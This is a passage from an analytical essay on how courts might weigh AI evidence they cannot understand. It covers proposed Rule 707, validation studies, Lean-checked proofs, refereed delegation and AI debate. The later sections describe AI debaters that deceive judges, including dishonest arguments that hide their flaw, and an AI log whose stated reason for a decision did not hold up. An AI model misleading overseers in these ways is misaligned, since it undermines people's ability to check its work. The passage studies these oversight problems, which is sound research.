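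A judge can also appoint a neutral expert. This is normal in Germany and France but rare in the United States. In 1996, Sam Pointer, the judge in charge of thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to review the claim that implants caused diseases of the immune system. Two years later, they reported that the evidence did not support it. A judge who appoints an expert chooses the questions and can reject the answers, though judges rarely do so. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal judges for *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993). About a fifth of those who replied had appointed an expert, and the outcome had nearly always matched the expert's advice.

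An English judge hearing a case about a collision at sea may sit with assessors, who are experienced mariners. They advise the judge on seamanship but do not give evidence, and the lawyers cannot cross-examine them. In a 2004 case about the ship *Bow Spring*, the Court of Appeal ruled that the judge should tell both sides what the assessors have advised and let them respond. The judge then decides whether to follow the advice.

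Some courts appoint experts as judges. At Germany's Federal Patent Court, a panel deciding whether a patent is valid has two judges trained in law and three trained in science or engineering. All five vote, so the technical judges can outvote the legal ones. A similar panel could follow the power-flow equations in the grid case without help. But the parties cannot cross-examine a judge, and a technical judge who learned the subject twenty years ago may be confident in outdated knowledge.

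All these arrangements require somebody who understands the matter, and nobody understands the agent's choice of Mill.

### Whether a judge can know which expert is right

Scott Brewer, a legal philosopher, argued in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998) that courts' usual reliance on experts fails even when the experts understand the matter perfectly. A court calls experts because the judge or jury lacks some knowledge. If the experts disagree, the judge would need that same knowledge to choose between them on the science, and so has to rely on something else.

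Brewer considers how a judge without expertise might choose between competing experts. The judge can easily dismiss an expert who contradicts himself, but two competent experts can disagree while each remains consistent. Both may also have excellent credentials, and it takes some expertise to know which credentials matter. A confident manner in the witness box is poor evidence of truth, particularly when the witness has testified many times before. A judge who relies on these signs may pick the right expert, but only by luck, so the resulting belief would not be justified.

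Brewer considers this unjust to the loser as well as a weakness in the system. He argues that the loser has a right to "intellectual due process", meaning a decision whose reasoning is not arbitrary. He concludes that whoever decides the case must have both the legal authority to do so and enough scientific training to understand the dispute. Germany's patent judges come close to meeting this requirement.

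The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the best-known reply in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Most of what anyone knows comes from trusting other people, and this trust can be justified if there are good indirect signs that those people are reliable. A layperson can notice which experts answer objections and which avoid them, ask what other experts think, and find out who is paying them. Above all, a layperson can look at an expert's record. For example, anyone can see whether a solar eclipse happens when an astronomer said it would, even though few people could calculate the date themselves.

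A simple calculation shows how much a record can be worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that one expert has been right on 90 per cent of similar yes-or-no questions and the other on 60 per cent, and that they make their mistakes independently. They now disagree, so exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the better expert is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.86

A judge who follows the better expert for this reason is not guessing, even without understanding the science. If both experts had been right 90 per cent of the time, each would have a 0.5 probability of being right in this dispute, and the judge would be in the position Brewer describes.

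Hired experts are often in that second position, and the way parties choose them makes matters worse. If the developer consults ten engineers, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of reaching the right answer, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. So if the right answer would hurt the developer's case, the developer can probably find a well-qualified engineer who sincerely believes otherwise, and the judge will never hear about the other nine.

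Brewer's argument is therefore strong against a contest between hired experts with equal credentials and no known record. It is much weaker against neutrally appointed experts, or where somebody has measured how often a method is right. His remedy also fails when the reasoning is beyond everyone, since no training would qualify a judge as an expert in it, but a record of how often the method is right might still be available.

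### How many judges understand the tests

A record helps only if the judge can understand it. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 American state judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). They asked about the *Daubert* criteria, and the judges' answers on how they would apply them showed whether they understood the terms. Nearly all the judges approved of their role as gatekeepers. Most understood peer review and general acceptance, but only about one in twenty clearly understood falsifiability, and about as few understood error rates.

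The judges did best on the criteria that let them defer to scientists and worst on those that required them to reason scientifically themselves. The survey is old, and it covered state judges, some from states that had not adopted *Daubert*. It also tested whether judges could explain the terms, but a person may apply a concept sensibly without being able to define it.

In *Variations in Reliability and Validity Do Not Influence Judge, Attorney, and Mock Juror Decisions About Psychological Expert Evidence* (2019), Jacqueline Chorn and Margaret Kovera gave judges, lawyers and mock jurors expert evidence of differing scientific quality, and found that the quality did not influence their decisions. The experiment covered only psychological evidence, but it tested something closer to what judges do than the earlier survey did.

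### When the jury cannot follow the case

Two American appeals courts have considered what happens when the people who must decide a case cannot understand it. The US Constitution guarantees a jury in many civil cases and also guarantees due process, which includes a rational decision.

*In re U.S. Financial Securities Litigation* (1979) arose from the collapse of a property company. The trial judge expected the trial to last about two years and decided, though neither side had asked, to hold it without a jury. The federal appeal court for the western states reversed that decision. It did not accept that any case was too complex for a jury, or that one judge would necessarily understand the evidence better than a jury would. It said the lawyers had a duty to present confusing evidence more clearly.

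A year later, another federal appeals court disagreed in *In re Japanese Electronic Products* (1980). American television makers alleged that Japanese competitors had conspired for decades to sell at artificially low prices in the United States. Discovery had produced millions of documents. The court held that due process can override the right to a jury if a case is so complex that a jury could not decide it rationally. It told the trial court to consider the size of the case, the difficulty of the ideas, and whether the issues could go to the jury separately. The defendants eventually won without a trial.

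The second court was right that a verdict from jurors who cannot follow the evidence is close to random. It gave the case to a judge instead, who could take longer, reread the documents and write out reasons. That solves the problem only if the judge would understand more than the jury. A judge who spent a year studying a trillion parameters would know no more than a juror about why the agent chose Mill.

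However, the judge would be better placed to assess the tests. They raise difficult but ordinary questions, such as whether the engineers corrected the sensor reading properly and whether the developer changed the method halfway through. A court could apply the two decisions to these questions and use the burden of proof to deal with the missing explanation.

### Reviewing the science or the procedure

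Judges argued over a similar problem when they reviewed the decisions of expert agencies. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged a decision by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cut the amount of lead in petrol. The studies were inconclusive, and the judges disagreed about how closely to examine them. The court narrowly upheld the agency's decision.

David Bazelon, one of the judges in the majority, thought judges should not evaluate the science themselves. He wrote that substantive review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges is dangerously unreliable". Courts should instead check that the agency had disclosed its evidence and had heard and answered its critics, so that other scientists could find the mistakes. Harold Leventhal, who also voted for the agency, replied that Congress had given agencies so much power on the understanding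 that courts would check how they used it. Judges therefore had to learn enough of the background to tell whether a decision was rational, while leaving the agency to choose among reasonable views.

Two years later, in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court set back Bazelon's approach by holding that judges generally could not make agencies follow procedures beyond those required by law. But the disagreement is about more than American agencies, and each judge had found a weakness in the other's position. Judges who try to redo the science will make mistakes, but if they look only at procedure, they may approve an absurd decision that was reached carefully and openly.

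Suppose a public authority ran the grid agent. Bazelon would have asked whether the authority had published its tests, invited outside engineers to attack them and answered their criticisms. Leventhal would also have asked whether the tests included freezing nights, and whether the results could rationally support letting the agent choose which districts lost power. Neither approach requires the judge to follow the agent's reasoning, but a judge using Leventhal's would notice if everyone consulted had overlooked the weather.

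### Rule 707 and AI evidence without an expert

AI allows witnesses without expertise to present output that resembles an expert opinion, which until recently nearly always came with an expert. A police officer with no technical training can run a photograph through a face-recognition program and tell a jury whom it matched. Furman's report compares such a witness to somebody who merely "pressed the button". If an expert had relied on the program, Rule 702 would have required proof that the method was reliable, but the rule does not clearly apply when there is no expert.

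The evidence committee proposed to close this gap with a new Rule 707. The published text covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would have fallen under Rule 702 if a witness had testified to it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The text exempted simple scientific instruments. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment from August 2025 until February 2026.

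Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, Furman counts three that supported the rule as it stood, 27 that wanted changes and 27 that opposed it. Grimm and Grossman (2026), a retired judge and a computer scientist who have written widely on AI evidence, found several features of the rule quite helpful on reliability. Many other commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was so broad that it might cover faxes and e-mails.

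Some critics feared that proposed Rule 707, which was meant to keep out bad evidence, would let more of it in. *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), by the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, makes this argument. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), a law-journal commentary, quotes a similar warning from Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents companies and defence lawyers, that courts would read the rule "as authorization, not as a hurdle or prohibition". The worry is understandable, because parties that had needed an expert might think the rule let them do without one. But the rule would have added requirements for evidence that could otherwise be admitted with hardly any, so its effect would have depended on how strictly judges applied them.

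Other critics objected to using Rule 702 itself. In testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for a January hearing, they argued that readers should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into standards for machines and algorithms. The committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, rejected a separate standard because an expert who relied on AI would then have to meet two different tests.

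The Justice Department thought the exercise premature. Its representative told the committee in May 2026 that the problem of parties offering AI evidence without an expert was still only anticipated, and that judges could already require experts when needed. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. She said, for example, that a program that only copies a phone's contents may need no expert, but one that uses AI to infer who is connected to whom does work that an analyst would otherwise do.

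### The May 2026 redraft

The committee considered three new versions. One required an expert to prove that the AI was reliable before the judge admitted its output. The strictest also required an expert at the trial, so that the other side could cross-examine someone. Members preferred the third, which was more flexible.

This version applies to "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated evidence", drops the exception for simple instruments and requires the party to give notice. It sets out the four requirements in full. To meet them, a party must ordinarily provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence". In exceptional circumstances, the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

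The committee decided unanimously to discuss the redraft with technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn, alongside a draft rule on deepfakes. It did not send the redraft out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of proposed Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect.

Before the autumn meeting, LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* asked whether the other side could meaningfully test AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. The redraft would allow such a trial, because an expert could persuade the judge in a written statement and the jury might then see only the AI's answer. In its draft note, the committee suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. That would help a little, but the other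 side would still have no expert to cross-examine.

The committee met in Boston on 15 October. The meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. Rule 707's prospects are now poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The committee's parent body would have to approve a new round of public comment. It next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*.

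Another proposal, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), comes from an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who would extend the rule against hearsay to AI. Witnesses generally may not repeat what another person told them in order to prove that it is true. Bellin would treat what an AI system told them in the same way, so an officer could not testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. The exceptions to the hearsay rule would then help judges decide what to let in. The committee had doubted that hearsay law fits, because its usual remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can do that with an AI system. In Canada, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that Ontario expected to have the text of its own draft rules in November.

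### When no expert can explain

The redraft calls for an expert to explain how a system "reliably produced" its output. This could mean explaining how the system got from its inputs to its answer, or only explaining why the court should trust the answer. An expert can do both for a breath-alcohol meter, but usually only the second for a large neural network.

Under the committee's draft note, if nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable, and exclude the evidence. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system learned and show, for example with validation studies, that it seldom makes mistakes. In a validation study, researchers give the system questions whose answers they already know and count its errors.

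A serious argument for requiring an explanation of the process is that a low average error rate does not show whether the system made a mistake in a particular case. When a human expert explains each step, the other side can look for the step that went wrong. The Supreme Court held in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge may exclude an opinion that is connected to the data "only by the ipse dixit of the expert", or say-so. An unexplained answer from an AI system seems to rest on the same kind of say-so.

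Yet courts have long accepted evidence from sources that cannot explain themselves. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a police dog that had signalled that there were drugs in a truck. Nobody can say exactly what a dog smells or how it decides to react, but the Court held that good results in controlled tests could justify relying on the dog's signal. That case concerned a search, which requires less evidence than a conviction, and the officers could check whether the dog was right by looking in the truck.

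Human experts' judgments can also be hard to explain. A fingerprint examiner can point to matching features but cannot fully explain how they add up to a match. In 2016, a council of scientists advising the American president recommended judging such examiners by black-box studies, in which examiners compare prints whose source the researchers know. One study it reviewed suggested that false matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306, and another suggested 1 in 18. For decades, examiners had told juries that the method was practically infallible. Their explanations had sounded convincing, and testing was needed to reveal the errors.

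Courts should therefore give validation more weight than the redraft allows. A court that demands an explanation will usually get one, but it may be no more faithful than the sentence in the grid agent's log. A party with a fluent expert and an untested system could then do better than one with a well-tested system that nobody claims to understand. The redraft would be better if it required good tests in every case and treated any explanation of the process as valuable extra evidence.

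Tests do not remove the need for judgement. Under the draft note, judges should ask whether the system was tested in circumstances similar to the case, whether people independent of the developer evaluated it, and whether the other side could examine it. Judges can answer these questions without a computer science degree, but they do need to understand error rates, which few of the judges in the Gatowski survey did. A court-appointed expert would often be more useful here than in an ordinary dispute, because they could design the test as well as interpret it.

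### Three kinds of evidence about the grid

How this applies to the grid case depends on what a party wants to prove with the AI's output. The family's engineer would testify as an ordinary expert under Rule 702, describing what the agent did in each rerun much as a toxicologist describes what happened to cells in a dish. The jury would not have to believe anything the agent said, and the engineer would not have to explain its reasoning. The developer could cross-examine the engineer about the temperature estimate, the number of runs and the simulation.

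By contrast, the judge should keep out the sentence in the agent's log if the operator offers it to prove that the agent cut off Mill because the forecast load exceeded a limit. The operator would be offering the agent's own account as true, without an expert, so the redrafted Rule 707 might apply. No expert could explain how the agent produced the sentence, and the stated reason failed when an expert tested it on altered versions of the night. The family could still use the sentence to show what the operator's staff had read and relied on, since that does not depend on whether it was true.

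The hardest case would be a second AI system. Suppose the family's lawyers use a forensic program that reads the agent's records and activations and names the most likely cause of a power cut. It blames the sensor, and nobody can explain how it reached this conclusion. To validate it, engineers create 500 simulated power cuts, planting a known cause in each, and see how often the program finds it. These are the results, all invented:

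| Simulated power cuts | Number | Program names the right cause | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In freezing weather | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| In other weather | 460 | 443 | 96% |
| All | 500 | 465 | 93% |

The judge should exclude the program's answer, because the man died on a freezing night and the program is wrong almost half the time on such nights. The family would naturally point to its overall accuracy of 93 per cent, but the judge could see the problem from the table alone. If the program had been right in 39 of the 40 freezing cases, there would be a good argument for admitting its answer, provided that the developer had also been able to test the program.

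The family might try to avoid Rule 707 by asking its engineer to adopt the program's conclusion. Rule 702 would then require the engineer to justify relying on the program. The jury would at least see a witness answer questions, but the engineer could answer only about the tests and would know no more than the judge about why the program identified the sensor as the cause.

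## Checking a result without following the reasoning

The engineers who tested the forensic program knew the right answers because they had planted the faults themselves. In a real dispute nobody has the answer in advance, but some answers are much easier to check than to find. Working out by hand which two prime numbers multiply to make 8,633 takes patience, but anyone told they are 89 and 97 can confirm it in a minute, whether the numbers came from a mathematician, an AI system or a lucky guess. Computer scientists use the term "certificate" for a short piece of evidence that lets someone confirm a result is right without following how it was found.

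### Proving that no other plan was better

Suppose the operator argues that the agent's plan was the least harmful one available. The court first needs a way to measure harm. In this example, with invented figures, each megawatt cut counts as 3 units of harm in Mill and 2 in Harbour. A plan that cuts m MW from Mill and h MW from Harbour therefore does 3m + 2h units of harm. The plan must cut at least 100 MW in total, so m + h ≥ 100, and can cut no more than 60 MW from Harbour, so h ≤ 60. The agent cut 40 MW from Mill and 60 MW from Harbour, which did 3 × 40 + 2 × 60 = 240 units of harm.

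The operator can prove in one line that no plan does less harm:

3m + 2h = 3(m + h) − h ≥ 3 × 100 − 60 = 240

Because m + h is at least 100, three times that sum is at least 300. Subtracting h, which is at most 60, leaves at least 240. Every permitted plan therefore does at least 240 units of harm, and the agent's plan does exactly 240.

A judge can follow this with school algebra, and it holds however the agent chose its plan. A real grid has many more districts and power lines, which makes the best plan harder to find, but the check stays simple. The operator supplies one number for each limit on the plan (here 3 for the total and 1 for Harbour's capacity), and someone can do the multiplication in a spreadsheet. This works when the harm and the limits are proportional to the megawatts. For other problems, such as finding the quickest order for restarting power stations after a blackout,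 it may be easy to check that a plan works, but there may be no short proof that it is the best.

The algebra also assumes that the shortage was 100 MW. That figure came from forecasts, and if the faulty sensor made Mill seem colder than it was, the agent may have overestimated the shortage. If the true shortage had been 70 MW, the least harmful plan would have taken only 10 MW from Mill. At 60 MW or less, Mill could have kept all its power. The operator's proof is valid whichever figure is true, so the court needs separate evidence of the size of the shortage.

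The proof also covers only the options someone listed. Suppose a third district, Quay, could have shed 20 MW at 2.5 units of harm per MW. The agent's plan would then not have been the best, because taking 60 MW from Harbour, 20 from Quay and 20 from Mill would have caused only 230 units of harm.

Another question is who set the weights. Somebody at the operator or a regulator may have chosen them, or the agent may have learned them from old decisions. With only two districts they hardly matter, since Harbour's limit means that at least 40 MW must come from Mill. With Quay available, they determine who loses power. If Quay's weight were 3.5 instead of 2.5, the agent's original plan would be the best again. Mill's single weight also applies to every street in the district, although cutting off a man on a ventilator is far worse than cutting off an empty office. The court can check the sums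 without settling these questions, but it cannot call the plan justified until somebody has defended the weights.

### Proofs that only a computer has read

Mathematicians have recently accepted results with far longer certificates. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer nearly always does the checking because there are so many steps. The most popular program among mathematicians is Lean, whose community library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems.

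In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after four years the journal's referees said they were 99 per cent certain it was right but could not check everything. Turning it into a formal proof, which a computer can check, then took about 20 years of human work. AI has made this kind of work much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had taken 11 days.

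On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly prime numbers occur. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and he published it as 17 million lines of Lean code with no explanatory paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas without a single comment, and that Alpöge wrote he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. The written version is about 60,000 pages long, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

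Mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. Several checking programs, some written by outsiders in different programming languages, then checked the whole proof and accepted it. Two of these programs have been formally proved, assuming standard set theory, never to accept a false proof. The programs worked from an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

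These precautions would suit a court well because nobody had to trust Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic. Independent volunteers repeated the checks with tools that Anthropic had not supplied. If the grid's developer offered a machine-checked proof that its agent could never cut off a protected street, the family should be able to run its own checker.

The family should also read what the developer had proved. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, shows why in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is roughly the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean that look right but are false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, but other mistranslations produce a true but much weaker statement, whose proof a computer will verify. In October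 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

Reading the statement can be a large job. Buzzard describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous result in algebra, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. He had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all. "Protected street" would need a definition too. If the developer had defined it as a street with a registered hospital, even a perfect proof could have left the man on the ventilator without protection.

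### Accepting a proof before understanding it

Hardly anyone now doubts the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians disagree about what else they wanted from a proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *¿Una prueba matemática que sólo una máquina entiende es una prueba?* (Wicho, 2026) reports a joke by the astrophysicist Katie Mack that people used to be reasonably sure of the hypothesis without knowing why it held, and now they are sure without knowing why.

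In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objected that "no human being can reasonably claim to be responsible for" the document, or even to understand it, and that AI companies' way of producing proofs excuses people from responsibility for scientific work. It also doubted that anyone could confirm the proof with full certainty. The Lean community's checks have largely answered that doubt, but they do not provide an author who can answer questions about the argument.

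In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says he believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority." He does not think he knows such a result is true until he has studied it himself. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede explain in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that this matters to mathematicians because a traditional proof gives people a reason to believe a result without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle they can go through the proof alone.

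Relying on Lean is very different from relying on an expert witness, because a sceptic can run the proof through five checkers or write another, and nobody can check an expert's thinking that way. A judge who does none of this still relies on someone's testimony, but the testimony is that a program finished without an error, which the other side can easily test.

An argument that people can read isn't necessarily more reliable. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's human-written, 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft within hours.

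The Clay Mathematics Institute has not hurried to award the million dollars it offers for solving the problem. According to its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the principles behind its rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The institute can wait years for mathematicians to work out what the proof means, but a court has a case to decide. For a question such as whether any plan would have done less harm, the court needs only the correct answer.

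Other legal questions concern how the result came about. In *The Real Problem with AI Might Be a Legal One* (Charles, 2026), an American lawyer compares the Riemann proof to knowing that a climber has reached a summit without knowing the route. When several automated systems have acted on each other's outputs, there may be no record of how someone's carelessness led to an injury. A certificate that the final plan was good won't reveal that connection, though rerunning the systems sometimes can.

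### What a clean record can prove

Most decisions come without a certificate, so the operator may rely on the agent's record instead. Suppose engineers have reviewed 600 of its earlier power cuts and found none that was unjustified (another invented figure). If the agent makes an unjustified cut with probability p, and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none in 600 is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before a clean record became very unlikely, meaning a chance of less than 5 per cent:

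(1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/600 = 0.5%

Even if the engineers reviewed 600 cases and found no mistakes, the agent could still be making an unjustified cut in as many as 1 in 200 cases. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, they would have to review about 30,000 cases without finding a mistake.

As with the forensic program, the tested cases must also resemble the one in dispute. If only 12 of the 600 cuts happened on freezing nights, the same method gives an upper limit of about 22 per cent for those nights. The reviewers must also be able to recognise an unjustified cut. If they relied on the reasons in the agent's log, which did badly when an expert tested them, the clean record may show only that the log always contained a plausible reason.

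Even an excellent average is weak evidence about a single case, partly because people do not sue at random. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 power cuts and 9,990 of them are justified. Most people who lose power for a good reason never go to a lawyer. If residents challenge 20 cuts, including all 10 unjustified ones, half the cuts that reach the court are unjustified. A judge who upheld every cut because the agent is right 99.9 per cent of the time would get those 10 cases wrong.

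The philosophers David Enoch and Levi Spectre and the law professor Talia Fisher argue in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012) that good evidence is usually sensitive to the truth, meaning that it would probably have been different if the claim were false. An honest eyewitness who says that a bus was blue would probably have given another colour if it had been red. The agent's record has the further problem of lacking this sensitivity, because the 600 earlier cuts would look the same whether or not the cut in Mill was justified. A rerun with a corrected sensor reading, however, might well give a different result.

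The record is better evidence about the operator's decision to deploy the agent. That decision affected thousands of future power cuts, so a careful operator should have looked at the average.

### Narrowing a disagreement to one step

When two parties run the same long calculation and report different answers, a judge who cannot repeat it can still make each party expose any mistake the other made. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum set out a method for this, called refereed delegation, in *Practical Delegation of Computation Using Multiple Servers* (2011).

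Suppose the calculation has 2³⁰ steps, a little over a billion, and the parties agree on where it started but not on where it ended. The judge asks each for a digital fingerprint of the computer's memory at the halfway point. If the fingerprints match, the parties first diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. The judge repeats this process on the half where they diverged. After 30 rounds, only one step remains, and the parties agree on the computer's memory before it but not after it. The judge can then carry out that step, which might be a single multiplication, to find out who was wrong.

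With this method, a calculation a thousand times as long needs only about ten more rounds. Arbitrum, a commercial network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses a similar procedure to settle disputes about whether someone has processed them correctly.

In the grid case, the method could settle a dispute between the two sides' engineers about what the saved copy of the agent does with a particular set of readings. The engineers would first have to agree on the software, the random seed and the exact rounding method, or they would reach different answers without either making a mistake. At least one of them must also be honest and competent, because if both make the same error, their fingerprints match and the judge has nothing to investigate. The method only confirms what the agent calculated from its readings, so it would not detect that a temperature reading was wrong.

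### Debate between AI systems

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei extended this idea to questions with no agreed calculation behind them. Two capable AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge, usually a person, and each earns a reward for winning. Suppose they debate whether the grid agent had to take 40 MW from Mill. One says that Quay had 20 MW to spare. The other replies that the line to Quay was under repair. The first then points to a maintenance record showing that the repair had ended at noon, so the judge only has to check that record rather than the whole grid.

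In theory, debate lets a judge settle harder questions than a certificate does. To prove that a chess move wins, a certificate might have to list an answer to every possible reply, which would make it impossibly long. In a debate, the opponent picks the reply it considers strongest, and the judge follows only that line of play. Irving and his co-authors also ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. A program that saw six random pixels identified the digit about 59 per cent of the time. When two debaters chose the six pixels, each trying to persuade the program of a different digit, it was right about 89 per cent of the time.

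AI debate resembles a common-law trial, in which the court relies on opposing parties to find the weak points in each other's cases and the judge often knows less about the subject than the witnesses do. But the debaters in most experiments are copies of one model, with equal ability and equal time, whereas the grid's developer could probably afford better lawyers and better AI than the family could. Lawyers also have duties to the court and can lose their careers for deceiving it, while an AI debater trained only to win has no reason to be honest except the risk that its opponent will catch it.

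### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a difficulty in judging debates in *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (2020). A dishonest debater can break a false claim into a long chain of plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, without either side knowing which. The honest debater can say that there must be a mistake somewhere but cannot point to it. A dishonest debater could make the same complaint about a sound argument, so the judge learns nothing from it. Refereed delegation avoids this problem because an honest party can calculate the correct state of the computer at any step and so can always find where the other side went wrong.

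*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each smaller claim is to be true, without finding the flaw. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and it gains or loses according to how far the estimate was from the truth.

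A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose a false argument has 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives every step a probability of 0.99. If the prover picks a step and says that 0.99 is too low, it gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. On average it gains

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

So the prover can't benefit from a flaw that it can't locate either. The estimates also add up to about one expected mistake in the chain, which gives the judge enough reason not to accept the conclusion.

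But if all 100 steps were true and the prover knew this, it would gain only 0.01 by challenging an estimate of 0.99. An honest prover might therefore struggle to defend a sound argument that depends on every step in a long chain. The guarantee in Brown-Cohen et al. requires arguments to be stable, so that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. Some true claims may have no stable argument. In court, a side that had to prove such a claim would lose even though it was right.

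### How well weaker judges do

The early experiments were encouraging when the judge lacked information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI debaters argue about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent without a debate, and weaker AI judges 76 per cent, against 48 per cent. Part of the benefit came from the debaters quoting the story. Later studies in which the judge could see all the material found smaller gains or none. Most legal evidence falls between these two situations, because a judge may be entitled to read ten million log entries but will never do so.

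Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and judges did worse with the consultant than with a debate. Many of the mistakes in consultancies with human participants happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. This supports the legal preference for hearing both sides, although an AI adviser that was free to choose its answer would presumably be wrong less often.

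In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge solutions to programming and logic problems. One model wrote a solution, another criticised it if it disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five combinations of models tested and made no real difference in the other two.

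A critic helped only when it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and when the judge treated its criticism as something to check. In the two cases where the critic didn't help, the judges checked less after it had spoken and treated its disagreement as testimony. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's opening statement. A court using AI advisers might therefore get most of the benefit from one independent critic, as long as someone then looks at the evidence the critic points to.

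The newest experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), also tested people. It examined whether debate could overcome a judge's existing beliefs. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about and wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false. About half the judges began with a mistaken general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will tend to accept a false statement about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the opposing statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

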